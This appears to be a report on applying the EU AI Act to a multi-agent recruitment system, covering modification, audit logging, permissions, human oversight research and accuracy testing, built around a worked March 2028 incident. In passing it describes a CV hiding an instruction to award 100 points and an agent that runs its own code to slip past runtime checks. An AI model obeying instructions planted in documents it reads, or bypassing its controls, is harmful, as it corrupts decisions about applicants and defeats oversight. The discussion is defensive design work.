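Schnurr applies the definition of substantial modification to a retailer whose system ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds an analysis of applicants' videos. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The table shows the same reasoning applied to the recruitment system.

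| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the scoring agent's model, following a plan and tests in its original file | Probably not | The initial assessment foresaw it |
| The vendor makes the same replacement without a plan | Probably | It can change accuracy and the ranking |
| The vendor removes the checking agent | Probably | The risk file relies on it |
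| The employer changes the scoring weights on the vendor's settings page | Unclear | The code stays the same, but the risks may change |
| The employer extends the system from shop jobs to all jobs | Unclear | The listed use is the same, but the applicants differ |
| The employer uses it to choose staff for promotion | Almost certainly | The purpose has changed |

The vendor can resolve the case of the scoring weights in advance by testing a range of settings, describing it in its file and blocking any setting outside that range.

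Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends partly on its effect, which the vendor may discover only later. The parsing prompt edit behind the March 2028 incident looked routine at the time, but it was arguably a substantial modification if the initial assessment had not foreseen such edits. The scoring agent's tests would have missed the problem, because nobody had changed that agent. The vendor therefore has to test the whole chain before each release, however small the edit.

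Many small updates can also add up to a large change. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of their combined effect, while keeping routine updates outside the regime. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in a high threshold.

### No single log holds the whole decision

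When a single model makes a decision, the prompt and reply capture most of it, but in the recruitment system each component has only part of the evidence, and different companies may hold those parts.

Guda and colleagues encountered this problem when their tools logged every call but left out the case number. An auditor who started from a refused applicant could not find the policy lookups and document checks behind the refusal. After the engineers made the case number compulsory on every tool call, internal audit could reconstruct the whole chain of calls for any case. The engineers had to change and retest every existing tool, so it is much less work to require the number before anyone builds or buys the tools.

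This kind of shared number is called a correlation identifier. In the recruitment system, it is the application number, such as A06731. It has to identify the application rather than the applicant, because one person may apply for two jobs. The application number alone isn't enough, because if a request to the scoring agent times out and the system tries again, the log may contain two scores for A06731. Each entry should therefore identify the attempt and the earlier event it used, so a reviewer can tell which profile led to which score.

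Logging each agent separately can still miss what happens between them. Suppose the parsing agent produces a profile listing nine jobs, but the software drops three to fit a length limit before the profile reaches the scoring agent. Both agents' logs look normal. The error becomes visible if the system records a fingerprint of the profile when it leaves the parsing agent and again when it reaches the scoring agent. Guda and colleagues likewise concluded that the messages between agents, rather than the calls to the model, had to be the main unit of evidence.

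They also propose a check before any outcome becomes final. Every event gets the next number in its case, and software looks for gaps, missing policy records and actions outside an agent's permissions. If the record fails the check, the case goes to a person. They prove that a case passes exactly when it meets their five conditions, but the proof assumes that:

- every tool call and model call goes through the controls;
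- the records contain every field that the check needs;
- the permission and policy data are correct;
- the components that remove personal data are inside the permitted region;
- nobody can alter the log unnoticed.

They consider the main practical risk to be a call that bypasses the controls. Even when every assumption holds, a complete record may describe a wrong decision. Their published software runs only on synthetic data, so the proof and the software are separate from the evidence of the live deployment.

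No agent's log records people who never enter the system. About one in nine legitimate applicants for the credit product, regardless of creditworthiness, could not complete the compulsory two-step login because they had only one working contact channel.

### Permissions and delegation

A complete trail shows what each agent did, but not whether it was allowed to do it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, divides authority into five layers: the user, the organisation that runs the system, the coordinating agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. Authority should shrink as it passes down. A recruiter may be allowed to reject anyone who applied for a vacancy, but the agent that reads one CV needs access only to that CV.

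| Component | May read | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing agent | One CV | Write a profile | Read other applications |
| Scoring agent | One profile and the job criteria | Write a score | Contact applicants |
| Checking agent | The CV, profile and score | Raise a flag | Change the score |
| Rule gate | The score, the flag and the recorded steps | Block an outcome | Make a decision |

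For each task, the log should record who delegated it, for which application, with which permissions and until when. A login record is not enough, because it proves only that a request came from the scoring agent, not that the request was within the agent's task.

Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking authority and content separately. A CV comes from an applicant, who has no authority over the ranking. If the CV contains a hidden instruction to award 100 points and the scoring agent follows it, the applicant has in effect used the agent's authority. The permission record alone would look correct, because the agent is allowed to write scores, so a reviewer also needs to trace the instruction back to the CV.

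Excessive permissions are a problem even if nobody misuses them. In the credit deployment, agents initially ran under service accounts that could do far more than any single task required. Internal reviewers found no abuse, but they recorded a control failure because they found no justification for the extra access.

### Rules for a sequence of actions

Permissions usually apply to one action at a time, but some violations only appear in a sequence. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential database and to send external emails, yet sending an email right after reading the database could leak the data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take the earlier steps into account. Each rule is a function:

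π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Each rule uses the agent, the steps so far, the proposed action, and shared facts about other agents to calculate the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. Instructions in a prompt are not rules in this sense, because they make a violation less likely but cannot block it.

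Kaptein and colleagues combine several rules by calculating the chance of at least one violation as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…. If two rules return 0.1 and 0.2, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The formula is right only if the risks are independent, so two rules that both look for unapproved emails would count much of the same risk twice. Most useful rules return only 0 or 1, which avoids this problem.

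One such rule for the recruitment system would block the rejection of a flagged applicant unless a recruiter had opened the original CV. The software can apply this rule without rereading the entire log because it needs only two stored values: whether the checking agent raised a flag and whether a recruiter has opened the CV.

The software must apply the rule before the action to prevent a violation, because a later check can only report one. An agent that can write and run its own code might also bypass the check, a problem that Kaptein and colleagues leave unresolved. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often such rules stop real violations or block legitimate work.

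### One application through all four components

The checking agent disputed the score for application A06731 on 2 March 2028, the day after the faulty parsing prompt went into service.

| Time | Component | Record | What this log alone suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:26:38 | Parsing agent | Profile 7c1e; 6% of the CV's text left out | Normal, because the alert counts only CVs with over 10% left out |
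| 09:26:45 | Scoring agent | Received profile 7c1e; score 41; unexplained career gap | A plausible score for this profile |
| 09:26:53 | Checking agent | Received the CV, profile 7c1e and the score; disputes the score because the CV lists parental leave | An error, but not what anyone did about it |
| 09:26:54 | Rule gate | No forbidden outcome | Correct under its current rules |
| 14:10:20 | Recruiter | Rejected from 187th place of 300; CV left unopened | An ordinary rejection |

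The shared number links these records. The matching fingerprints show that the profile did not change between agents, so the error arose in the parsing agent. The scoring agent gave a low score because of it. The checking agent caught the error, but the recruiter rejected the applicant anyway.

The rule requiring an opened CV would have blocked this rejection only if the vendor had run the gate again just before the decision. The gate now runs before the recruiter sees the ranking, when nobody has had a chance to open the CV. In the March incident, recruiters rejected 24 applicants without opening their CVs. The rule protects only applicants with a flag, and the checking agent failed to flag 21 of the people affected, so the rule would have protected at least three of the 24.

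### How errors compound

If each of four steps is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right 0.98⁴ = 92.2% of the time. Out of 40,000 applications, about 3,100 would have at least one error. With 12 such steps, all 12 would be right 78% of the time. To get all four steps right 98% of the time, the vendor would need each one to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Errors in a real system are rarely independent. If four steps, each 98% accurate, all failed on the same badly formatted CVs, 98% of applications would still be free of errors, compared with 92% if the errors never coincided. Multiplying the four accuracies therefore gives a figure close to the worst case, provided that each step is as accurate in the chain as it was in testing. Steps are often less accurate in the chain. For example, a vendor may measure 98% accuracy for the scoring agent using correct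 profiles, but in use the agent also receives the parsing agent's mistakes.

The multiplication also treats a checking agent as one more step that can fail, although its role is different. If the checker misses an error, the score stays as wrong as it was. If it disputes a correct score, a recruiter loses time and may change the score.

If parsing and scoring are each right 98% of the time, together they produce 1,584 wrong scores and 38,416 right ones a year. The table shows the result if the checking agent disputes 70% of the wrong scores, close to the share it caught in March (41 of 62).

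| Parsing and scoring, each | Right scores disputed | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% right | 1.3% | 1,109 | 475 | 499 | 69% |
| 98% right | 5% | 1,109 | 475 | 1,921 | 37% |
| 99.5% right | 1.3% | 279 | 120 | 515 | 35% |

In the top row, the checking agent disputes 4% of all scores, the usual level in the vendor's monitoring plan. If recruiters corrected every real error among the disputed scores and changed nothing else, accuracy would rise from 96.0% to 98.8%. In the middle row, recruiters would do nearly twice as many reviews to find the same errors. When the other agents improve, as in the bottom row, fewer errors remain, so a larger share of flags are false. Recruiters who learn that most flags are false may start to ignore them, so the vendor should reconsider the checking agent after every major improvement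 to the other agents.

A checking agent that can't see the original CV adds little, especially if it rereads the same profile with the same model, because it may repeat the same mistake. The rates in the table are invented, and the vendor would have to measure its own. The credit deployment doesn't provide rates the vendor could use instead. Guda and colleagues report that the system resolved about four in five cases on the same day, compared with a median of two to three days before, but they don't report how many of those results were correct. They helped to deploy the system, and its records are confidential.

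### One model and fixed rules

A simpler design would use one model to read and score the CV, followed by the same rule gate. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of system by how much of a decision someone could later reconstruct. It uses six categories of evidence, including the decision's context, its logic and any human override. Pure rule engines supply five of the six by design. Systems that combine a model with rules supply some in part, a model with human oversight supplies fewer, and systems of agents supply none in full.

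This analysis applies Solozobov's own framework and does not measure real systems. Its result for agents also fits the recruitment system poorly, because Solozobov is mainly concerned with agents that split up goals and delegate them across company boundaries, which scatters decisions, evidence and responsibility. The recruitment agents work in a fixed order with logged messages, so they are closer to a model combined with rules. The credit deployment also suggests that a company can restore much of the missing evidence if it rebuilds its tools.

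A single model is still easier to document and test than three agents. It has one prompt instead of three. If each agent can run on either an old or a new model, the three agents have eight possible combinations, and a single model has only two. The vendor can avoid most of these combinations by releasing all the agents together. If the model's supplier allows 60 calls a minute, the single model can handle 60 applications a minute and the three agents only 20.

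The vendor could recover some traceability by asking the single model to return an extracted profile along with its score. A reviewer could then spot a job missing from the profile, but could not be sure that the model had based the score on that profile. With separate agents, the profile is the input the scoring agent received.

A recruitment vendor is probably better off starting with a single model that both parses and scores applications. The vendor can run this model and the multi-agent system on the same past applications, have people check the results, and count the errors that only the multi-agent system catches. If the checking agent catches most of those errors, the vendor can add it to the single model without separating parsing from scoring.

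## Designing human oversight and showing that it works

A recruiter makes the final decision whether the vendor builds one model or three agents, but this did not protect applicant A06731. In March 2028, a recruiter rejected the applicant without opening the CV, even though the checking agent had disputed the score. Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and Article 26(2) requires the employer to choose those people and equip them for the job.

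### The five abilities

The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In the recruitment system, the vendor could provide for them like this:

| Ability | Possible design |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The screen shows how much of the CV the parsing agent left out |
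| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter sees the CV before the score, and training includes wrong scores |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note beside the score explains whether 72 means criteria met or rank |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The recruiter can move an applicant up or reopen a rejection without asking the vendor |
| Intervene or stop the system | A stop button halts scoring and rejections, while the careers site keeps accepting applications |

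Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too heavily, is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. The vendor must enable overseers to stay aware of it, but awareness may not change what they do. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this duty hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

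A stop button is of little use without staff to take over. About 770 applications would still arrive each week, and reading them at three minutes each would take one recruiter 39 hours, a full working week. An employer that can't spare those hours will hesitate to press the button.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but lets it organise its own staff. According to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, teams point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. Training records, a written power to override and the hours set aside for review would be better evidence, because a chart shows only who reports to whom. Whatever the chart shows, a recruiter who needs a manager's signature for every override has little authority.

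Article 14 adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. So the police may be exempt, even though their mistakes could lead to an arrest. The rule does not cover recruitment.

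### Every case, flagged cases or the whole process

Reviewing all 40,000 applications at three minutes each would take 2,000 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. Reviewing 10% of them would take 200 hours.

| Arrangement | Hours a year | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reviews every application | 2,000 | Patterns across applicants, and errors that a hurried recruiter accepts |
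| A recruiter reviews the 10% that the system flags | 200 | Every error without a flag |
| An analyst supervises the process through weekly figures | About 100, at two hours a week | Individual errors, and harm done before an alert |

Having a person read every application is the most expensive form of oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. A recruiter who reads 20 CVs an hour, one at a time, can also miss patterns across applicants. An unexplained career gap is unremarkable in a single profile, and only someone comparing dozens of profiles would have noticed in March that the gaps were all parental leave.

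People who review only flagged cases won't see the errors that the checking agent misses. With the invented error rates used earlier for the agents, the system produces 1,584 wrong scores a year and the checking agent misses 475 of them. The checking agent usually flags 4% of scores, so an employer that has planned to review 10% can use the other 6% for unflagged applications drawn at random. Those 2,400 applications would include about 30 of the 475 missed errors. Reviewing them would correct very few errors, but it would let the employer estimate that the checking agent misses roughly 300 to 650 a year.

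Weekly figures show patterns that no single review can, but they come too late for some applicants. By the time the vendor had traced the March fault, recruiters had rejected 30 of the people it affected. The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a rejection that nobody has looked at may well count as one.

The employer will probably need to combine several kinds of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) recommend at least three layers: people who correct single outputs in real time, people who watch overall performance and redesign the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a review that never changes an outcome is ineffective, however well documented, unless the outcomes were already right.

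### Do reviewers correct the AI?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight of AI-supported decisions with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They did timed sums, which stood for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained "generic" models that used gender and nationality, and "fair" models that did not. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

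Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, alone or with advice from one of the models, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. The researchers said which kind of model was giving the advice and warned that relying on the generic one might lead to discrimination.

The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical, and they were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair model the gender gap disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also turned choices against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. A small influence on each decision was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination overall. Even when the model's grades for two applicants differed by two points, the professionals picked the better-graded one only about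 55% of the time.

Most participants would have earned more by always following either model, and some overrode the fair model in favour of the kind of applicant they preferred, so frequent overriding was not a sign of good oversight here. Adding up numbers is very different from a real job, so the effects may be larger or smaller in recruitment. The Joint Research Centre nevertheless concluded, in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

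People followed the AI much more closely in an American experiment with 528 participants recruited online. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave them four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was an unqualified decoy. For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose mostly white candidates about 49% of the time. That figure rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates. When the AI had a milder bias and favoured white candidates in 74% of cases, participants did so in 75%. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

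The four qualified résumés were about equally good, so the AI's advice may have worked as a tie-breaker. The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice. But recruiters often choose between similarly qualified applicants, and a biased tie-breaker can exclude a group even if no single decision looks wrong.

Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters could choose whether to look at a list of AI recommendations before searching the CV database. Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so 1 means parity.

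| How the candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters using the list and then their own search | 0.85 |

The recruiters reduced the AI's gender bias but did not remove it. They had advantages that the participants in the experiments lacked. The search results hid names, photos and gender, and recruiters could find candidates whom the AI had not suggested. They viewed 106 CVs per job on average. However, they chose when to use the AI's list, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs in the last two rows may differ in ways that affect the ratio. Kaya and Bogers also know only whom the recruiters contacted, not whom the companies hired.

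For the recruitment vendor, a warning about bias is a weak safeguard on its own. Giving reviewers time and a source of information other than the score is more promising. Better AI may make oversight worse. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters performed worse than inexperienced ones when both received high-quality AI advice, a pattern described as "falling asleep at the wheel".

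### Whether anyone could have intervened

Suppose an authority asks the employer to prove that a recruiter could have prevented the rejection of A06731. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can satisfy the recording duty in Article 12 and still leave that question open. The argument has four steps:

1. A record answers a yes-or-no question only if its contents determine the answer.
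2. Whether a person could intervene depends on whether they had the authority to override the system and enough time to use it.
3. A bare log shows what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it, but not who had authority or how long they had.
4. A bare log therefore cannot settle the question, even if nobody has altered it.

Janssen holds that a record needs two features to support a legal finding rather than only raise a suspicion. It must connect events to legal categories, for example by marking a message as containing protected data. It must also show the relevant relation, such as who had authority over an action at the time.

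The first step is a definition and is hard to dispute. The step about bare logs is also true by definition, since Janssen uses "bare log" to mean a log without these details. The argument therefore matters only if real logs lack them too, and Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if they don't.

The recruitment log falls in between. It names the recruiter and shows that the rule gate cleared A06731 at 09:26:54 and the rejection came 4 hours and 43 minutes later, at 14:10:20. That is enough time for 94 three-minute reviews. But the log doesn't show whether the recruiter had 20 applications waiting that day or all 300, or whether the recruiter's account could override a ranking. The vendor could close most of this gap by adding the recruiter's permissions, the number of applications waiting and the deadline to event 9, which records the display of the ranking.

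The legal premise, that a log satisfies Article 12 even if it records nothing about the overseers, is less secure. Article 12 requires the system to record events relevant to the employer's monitoring, so an authority might find such a log inadequate. But the article expressly requires the names of the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification, which supports Janssen's reading. Janssen rates the premise as a defensible but contestable inference.

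The authority can also check staff rotas, permission settings and training records, which could show that the recruiter had the time and the power to intervene. Janssen's argument therefore shows that the log alone may not prove that oversight was possible, but the employer may still be able to prove it with other records.

Janssen has designed a test but has no results yet. Three panels of practitioners would answer the same questions, one from bare logs, one from logs that also link events to their origins, and one from logs with both links and legal labels. If the panel with bare logs did as well as the panel with links and labels on questions about relations between events, the criterion would be false or trivial. The labels look easier to do without than the links, because an expert reader can recognise an unlabelled rejection as a decision about a person, but no reader can work out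 from a timestamp whether the recruiter had permission to override.

### Measuring oversight at work

A record that a recruiter could intervene is not evidence that recruiters notice errors. The usual checks do not test this either. Buscemi and colleagues map the requirement for human agency and oversight to seven verification methods, such as confirming that a manual override exists. All seven are controls, and none tests how well people use them.

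*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) explains why procedure is a poor substitute for evidence that oversight works. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to oversee the system, but outsiders can see only that a company assigned and trained someone. Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The employer can test its recruiters directly, so Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, goes too far in concluding that a provider can certify the capability only by promising to pay when things go wrong. It is hard, though, to choose measures that recruiters can't satisfy by accident.

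| Measure | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Recruiters sometimes disagree with the system | The overrides may be wrong |
| Time per review | Recruiters had time to read the CV | An open CV is not necessarily a read one |
| Planted errors caught | Recruiters notice known faults | Easy faults say little about subtle ones |
| Agreement with a second, blind review | The score did not sway the decision | Both reviewers may share a prejudice |

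The override rate is easy to calculate from event 11, which records whether a decision departs from the ranking, but it doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose two recruiters each review 1,000 applications, 40 of which have wrong scores, and each overrides 40 scores, a rate of 4%. The first corrects 36 wrong scores and changes 4 correct ones, leaving 8 wrong. The second corrects 4 and changes 36 correct ones, leaving 72 wrong, compared with 40 if nobody had reviewed them. A review of recruitment research, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to the recommendations tended to get worse hires. The employer should therefore have someone check a sample of overrides as well as a sample of the scores that recruiters accepted.

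Time per review is the gap between opening the CV (event 10) and the decision (event 11). It sets an upper limit on reading time, so a gap of four seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the CV. A gap of three minutes is much weaker evidence that someone did read it, because the recruiter may have been on the phone. If the employer sets three minutes as a minimum, recruiters may wait before clicking. Averages are also misleading, since a recruiter can spend ten minutes on each promising applicant and a few seconds on everyone else.

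Planted test cases, which are invented applications with a known error in the score, come closest to testing the capability itself. If the employer plants 40 among 4,000 reviews, checking them takes recruiters only two hours a year. If recruiters catch 36, the catch rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. With ten recruiters, each gets four cases, which is too few to judge anyone individually.

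The main weakness of planted cases is that people who catch obvious errors may still follow a biased AI. In the American experiment, participants chose the unqualified decoy in 345 of 2,300 trials, and Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials. Participants in the remaining trials had passed this attention check, yet they still followed the AI's racial bias. An employer that plants only absurd errors, such as a top score for an empty CV, would learn only whether its recruiters are paying attention. It should also plant errors like the one in March, where a profile leaves out parental leave. To catch recruiters who override whatever the checking agent disputes, it should add false flags to some correct scores.

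The invented applicants must not push real ones down the ranking, and the vendor must exclude them from its weekly figures. The log should mark them as tests, in a way that recruiters cannot see. Recruiters should know in general that the employer runs such tests, although this may make them more alert.

In a blind second review, another recruiter judges the same CV without seeing the score. If recruiters who saw the scores reject 30% of applicants with career gaps and blind reviewers reject 15% of the same group, the score is probably influencing the decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends measuring these blind baselines, along with decision time, correction rate and the severity of errors. It treats nominal human review as weak evidence unless the reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

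### Responsibility without control

Some critics consider the oversight duty misguided because it makes people responsible for errors they cannot prevent. Gaube and colleagues, who support oversight in principle, warn that poor design can give overseers responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so, which creates an illusion of human control. They add that in some settings oversight may not be humanly possible.

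The log of the March incident lists every recruiter who rejected an applicant without opening the CV, so they are the easiest people to blame. But reading all 300 applications for one vacancy takes 15 hours. If the employer allowed five hours, a recruiter working down the ranking would have reached only the 100th applicant, and A06731 was ranked 187th. The checking agent didn't flag 21 of the affected applicants, and even a recruiter who studied their profiles would have seen only ordinary career gaps.

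The Act's duties and fines fall on the provider and the deployer, not on the recruiter, and Article 26(2) requires the employer to give the recruiter authority and support. An employer that gives a recruiter five hours for 300 applications has arguably breached that duty. However, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 prevents the employer from disciplining the recruiter.

Removing the recruiter would not solve the problem either. At Jobindex, the AI's recommendations were less fair than the selections recruiters made from them. Job seekers also care about having a person decide. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which they chose between hiring processes. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a process in which a person decided after AI suggestions than one in which AI decided alone. A bias audit added only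 6.8 points. An employer that advertises human review without giving recruiters time for it is therefore misleading applicants about something they value.

It is fairer to establish, for each error, who had the information, time and power to prevent it. A recruiter who had an hour to spare and ignored a flag should be held responsible for ignoring it. The manager who allowed five hours for 300 applications should be held responsible for the 200 that nobody read, and the vendor should be held responsible for the prompt that removed parental leave.

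## Testing accuracy and robustness

The vendor could have caught the prompt that removed parental leave by running it on ten old CVs before release, because the fault affected every applicant who listed such leave. Most faults affect fewer people, so finding them takes more test cases and some statistics.

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

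The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The cybersecurity rules cover outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the system's output, for example by poisoning training data, tampering with a pre-trained model or crafting inputs that mislead it. The recruitment vendor doesn't train its model, but any job applicant can submit a crafted input, so crafted inputs are the most immediate threat.

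Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, where biased output can shape later input. The recruitment agents do not learn by themselves, but the vendor might add recent hires to the scoring prompt as examples of good applicants. Recruiters would have chosen those hires from applicants the system had ranked highly, so an early bias would reinforce itself. It is unclear whether editing a prompt counts as learning under the Act. Either way, the vendor can weaken the loop by taking its examples from applications that recruiters read at random, whatever their rank.

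### From the risk analysis to a threshold

Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but until a benchmark covers recruitment, the vendor has to justify its own threshold. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, link the "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness to risk management under Article 9. That article requires the provider to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and to test against metrics and thresholds it defined beforehand.

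Suppose that one in five of the employer's 40,000 applicants each year is qualified, and that recruiters normally don't read applications that score below 60. A qualified applicant who scores below 60 is then wrongly rejected in practice. If 5% of the 8,000 qualified applicants score below 60, that is 400 wrongful rejections a year.

To defend 5%, the vendor should compare it with the alternatives. If recruiters working without the system wrongly reject 7%, the system wrongly rejects fewer people. Its errors may still do more harm, because different recruiters make different mistakes, while one system can reject the same person at every employer that uses it.

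The vendor should also work out how much extra work a stricter limit would require. For example, reading down to a score of 50 might cut the rate to 4% and spare 80 people, but recruiters would have to open 8,000 more CVs. At three minutes each, that would take 400 hours, or five hours for each person spared. An authority might accept this as a reason to stop at 5%. If the same 400 hours would spare 300 people, 5% would be hard to defend.

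### How far the standards have got

The European Commission requested separate specifications for accuracy and robustness, but the standards committee first covered both in one draft. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, closed comments on that draft on 6 January 2026. The committee appears to have split it since. Part 2 of the prEN 18229 series now covers transparency, although the project entry from DIN, the German standards institute, still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness".

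Accuracy is now Part 4, and robustness is Part 5. CEN-CENELEC describes Part 4 as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for providers in any sector, so it is unlikely to give an acceptable error rate for recruitment. DIN began national projects on both parts on 4 August 2026, and neither entry lists a draft. The logging standard's publication is planned for a year after the start of its national review. At that pace, Parts 4 and 5 would have to enter review this month to be ready when recruitment systems must comply.

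The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further along, since CEN sent the draft to its members for review in May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) is a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Portail Qualité lists two more unfinished international standards, on measuring performance in classification and recommendation (ISO/IEC 4213) and on testing AI (ISO/IEC 42119). The vendor can borrow methods from these drafts, but none gives a presumption of conformity.

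### A test plan for the recruitment system

The vendor could commit to the following plan before it runs any tests. The numbers are invented, and the vendor would have to justify its own.

| Step | Cases | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the error | None | An error is a qualified applicant scored below 60 |
| 2. Build and run the test set | 2,000 applications, 400 of them from qualified people | At most 12 errors |
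| 3. Test subgroups | 400 qualified applicants from each group at particular risk | The results rule out a gap of more than 5 points |
| 4. Repeat the runs | Six runs of each qualified applicant's CV | At most 2% of applicants land on both sides of 60 |
| 5. Vary the wording | Four versions of each CV | At most 5% land on both sides of 60 |
| 6. Inject faults | 300 damaged files and failed calls | No fault leads to a score |
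| 7. Try hostile text | New attacks for a fixed number of days | No attack raises a score |
| 8. Retest | Steps 2 to 7 after every model change | The new release passes every step |

Buscemi and colleagues suggest similar tests for robustness, including extreme loads, deliberate faults and simulated attacks. Under accuracy, however, they list only calibration, meaning that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If one in five applicants is qualified, a scoring agent that gave everyone a 20% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for choosing between applicants. The vendor therefore needs to count errors directly.

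### The error and the test set

The plan counts errors among qualified applicants only, rather than measuring overall accuracy. If 400 of 2,000 applicants are qualified, a system that gives everyone a score below 60 is right 80% of the time but rejects every qualified person. The vendor should separately report how many unqualified applicants score above 60, because recruiters lose time on them.

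Measuring accuracy requires someone to decide which applicants are qualified. Past hiring decisions are easy to use as labels, but they may be biased. It is better to have two recruiters judge each application against the job criteria without seeing the system's score, and a third settle disagreements. For 2,000 applications at three minutes each, the first two readings take 200 hours. If the two recruiters disagree about one CV in ten, some of the system's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

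Even careful test writers make many mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions that are easy for people. They discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions during quality checks, for reasons that included ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers. The recruitment vendor should have someone reread every CV that the system apparently gets wrong and a sample of those it apparently gets right. Rereading only the apparent errors would make the system look better than it is.

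The engineers who write the prompts should not see the test set. Otherwise they may adjust the prompts until the system handles those 2,000 applications correctly, without improving the results for other applicants.

### How many cases are enough

A measured error rate has a margin of uncertainty. For a rate p measured on n people, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Qualified applicants tested | Margin for a 5% error rate |
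|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 points |
| 400 | 2.1 points |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points |

With 400 people, a measured error rate of 5% is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 7%. Halving that margin would take four times as many people. With 50 people, the formula gives a range that starts below zero because it is too crude for so few errors. An exact calculation for 3 errors in 50 people gives about 1% to 17%.

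A measured rate of 5% therefore doesn't show that the true rate is at most 5%. To be 95% confident of that, the vendor can allow only 12 errors among 400 people, or 3%, which is the rule in the plan. A system with a true rate of 3% would fail this rule about two times in five. With 1,600 people, the vendor could allow 65 errors, or 4.1%, and the same system would almost always pass.

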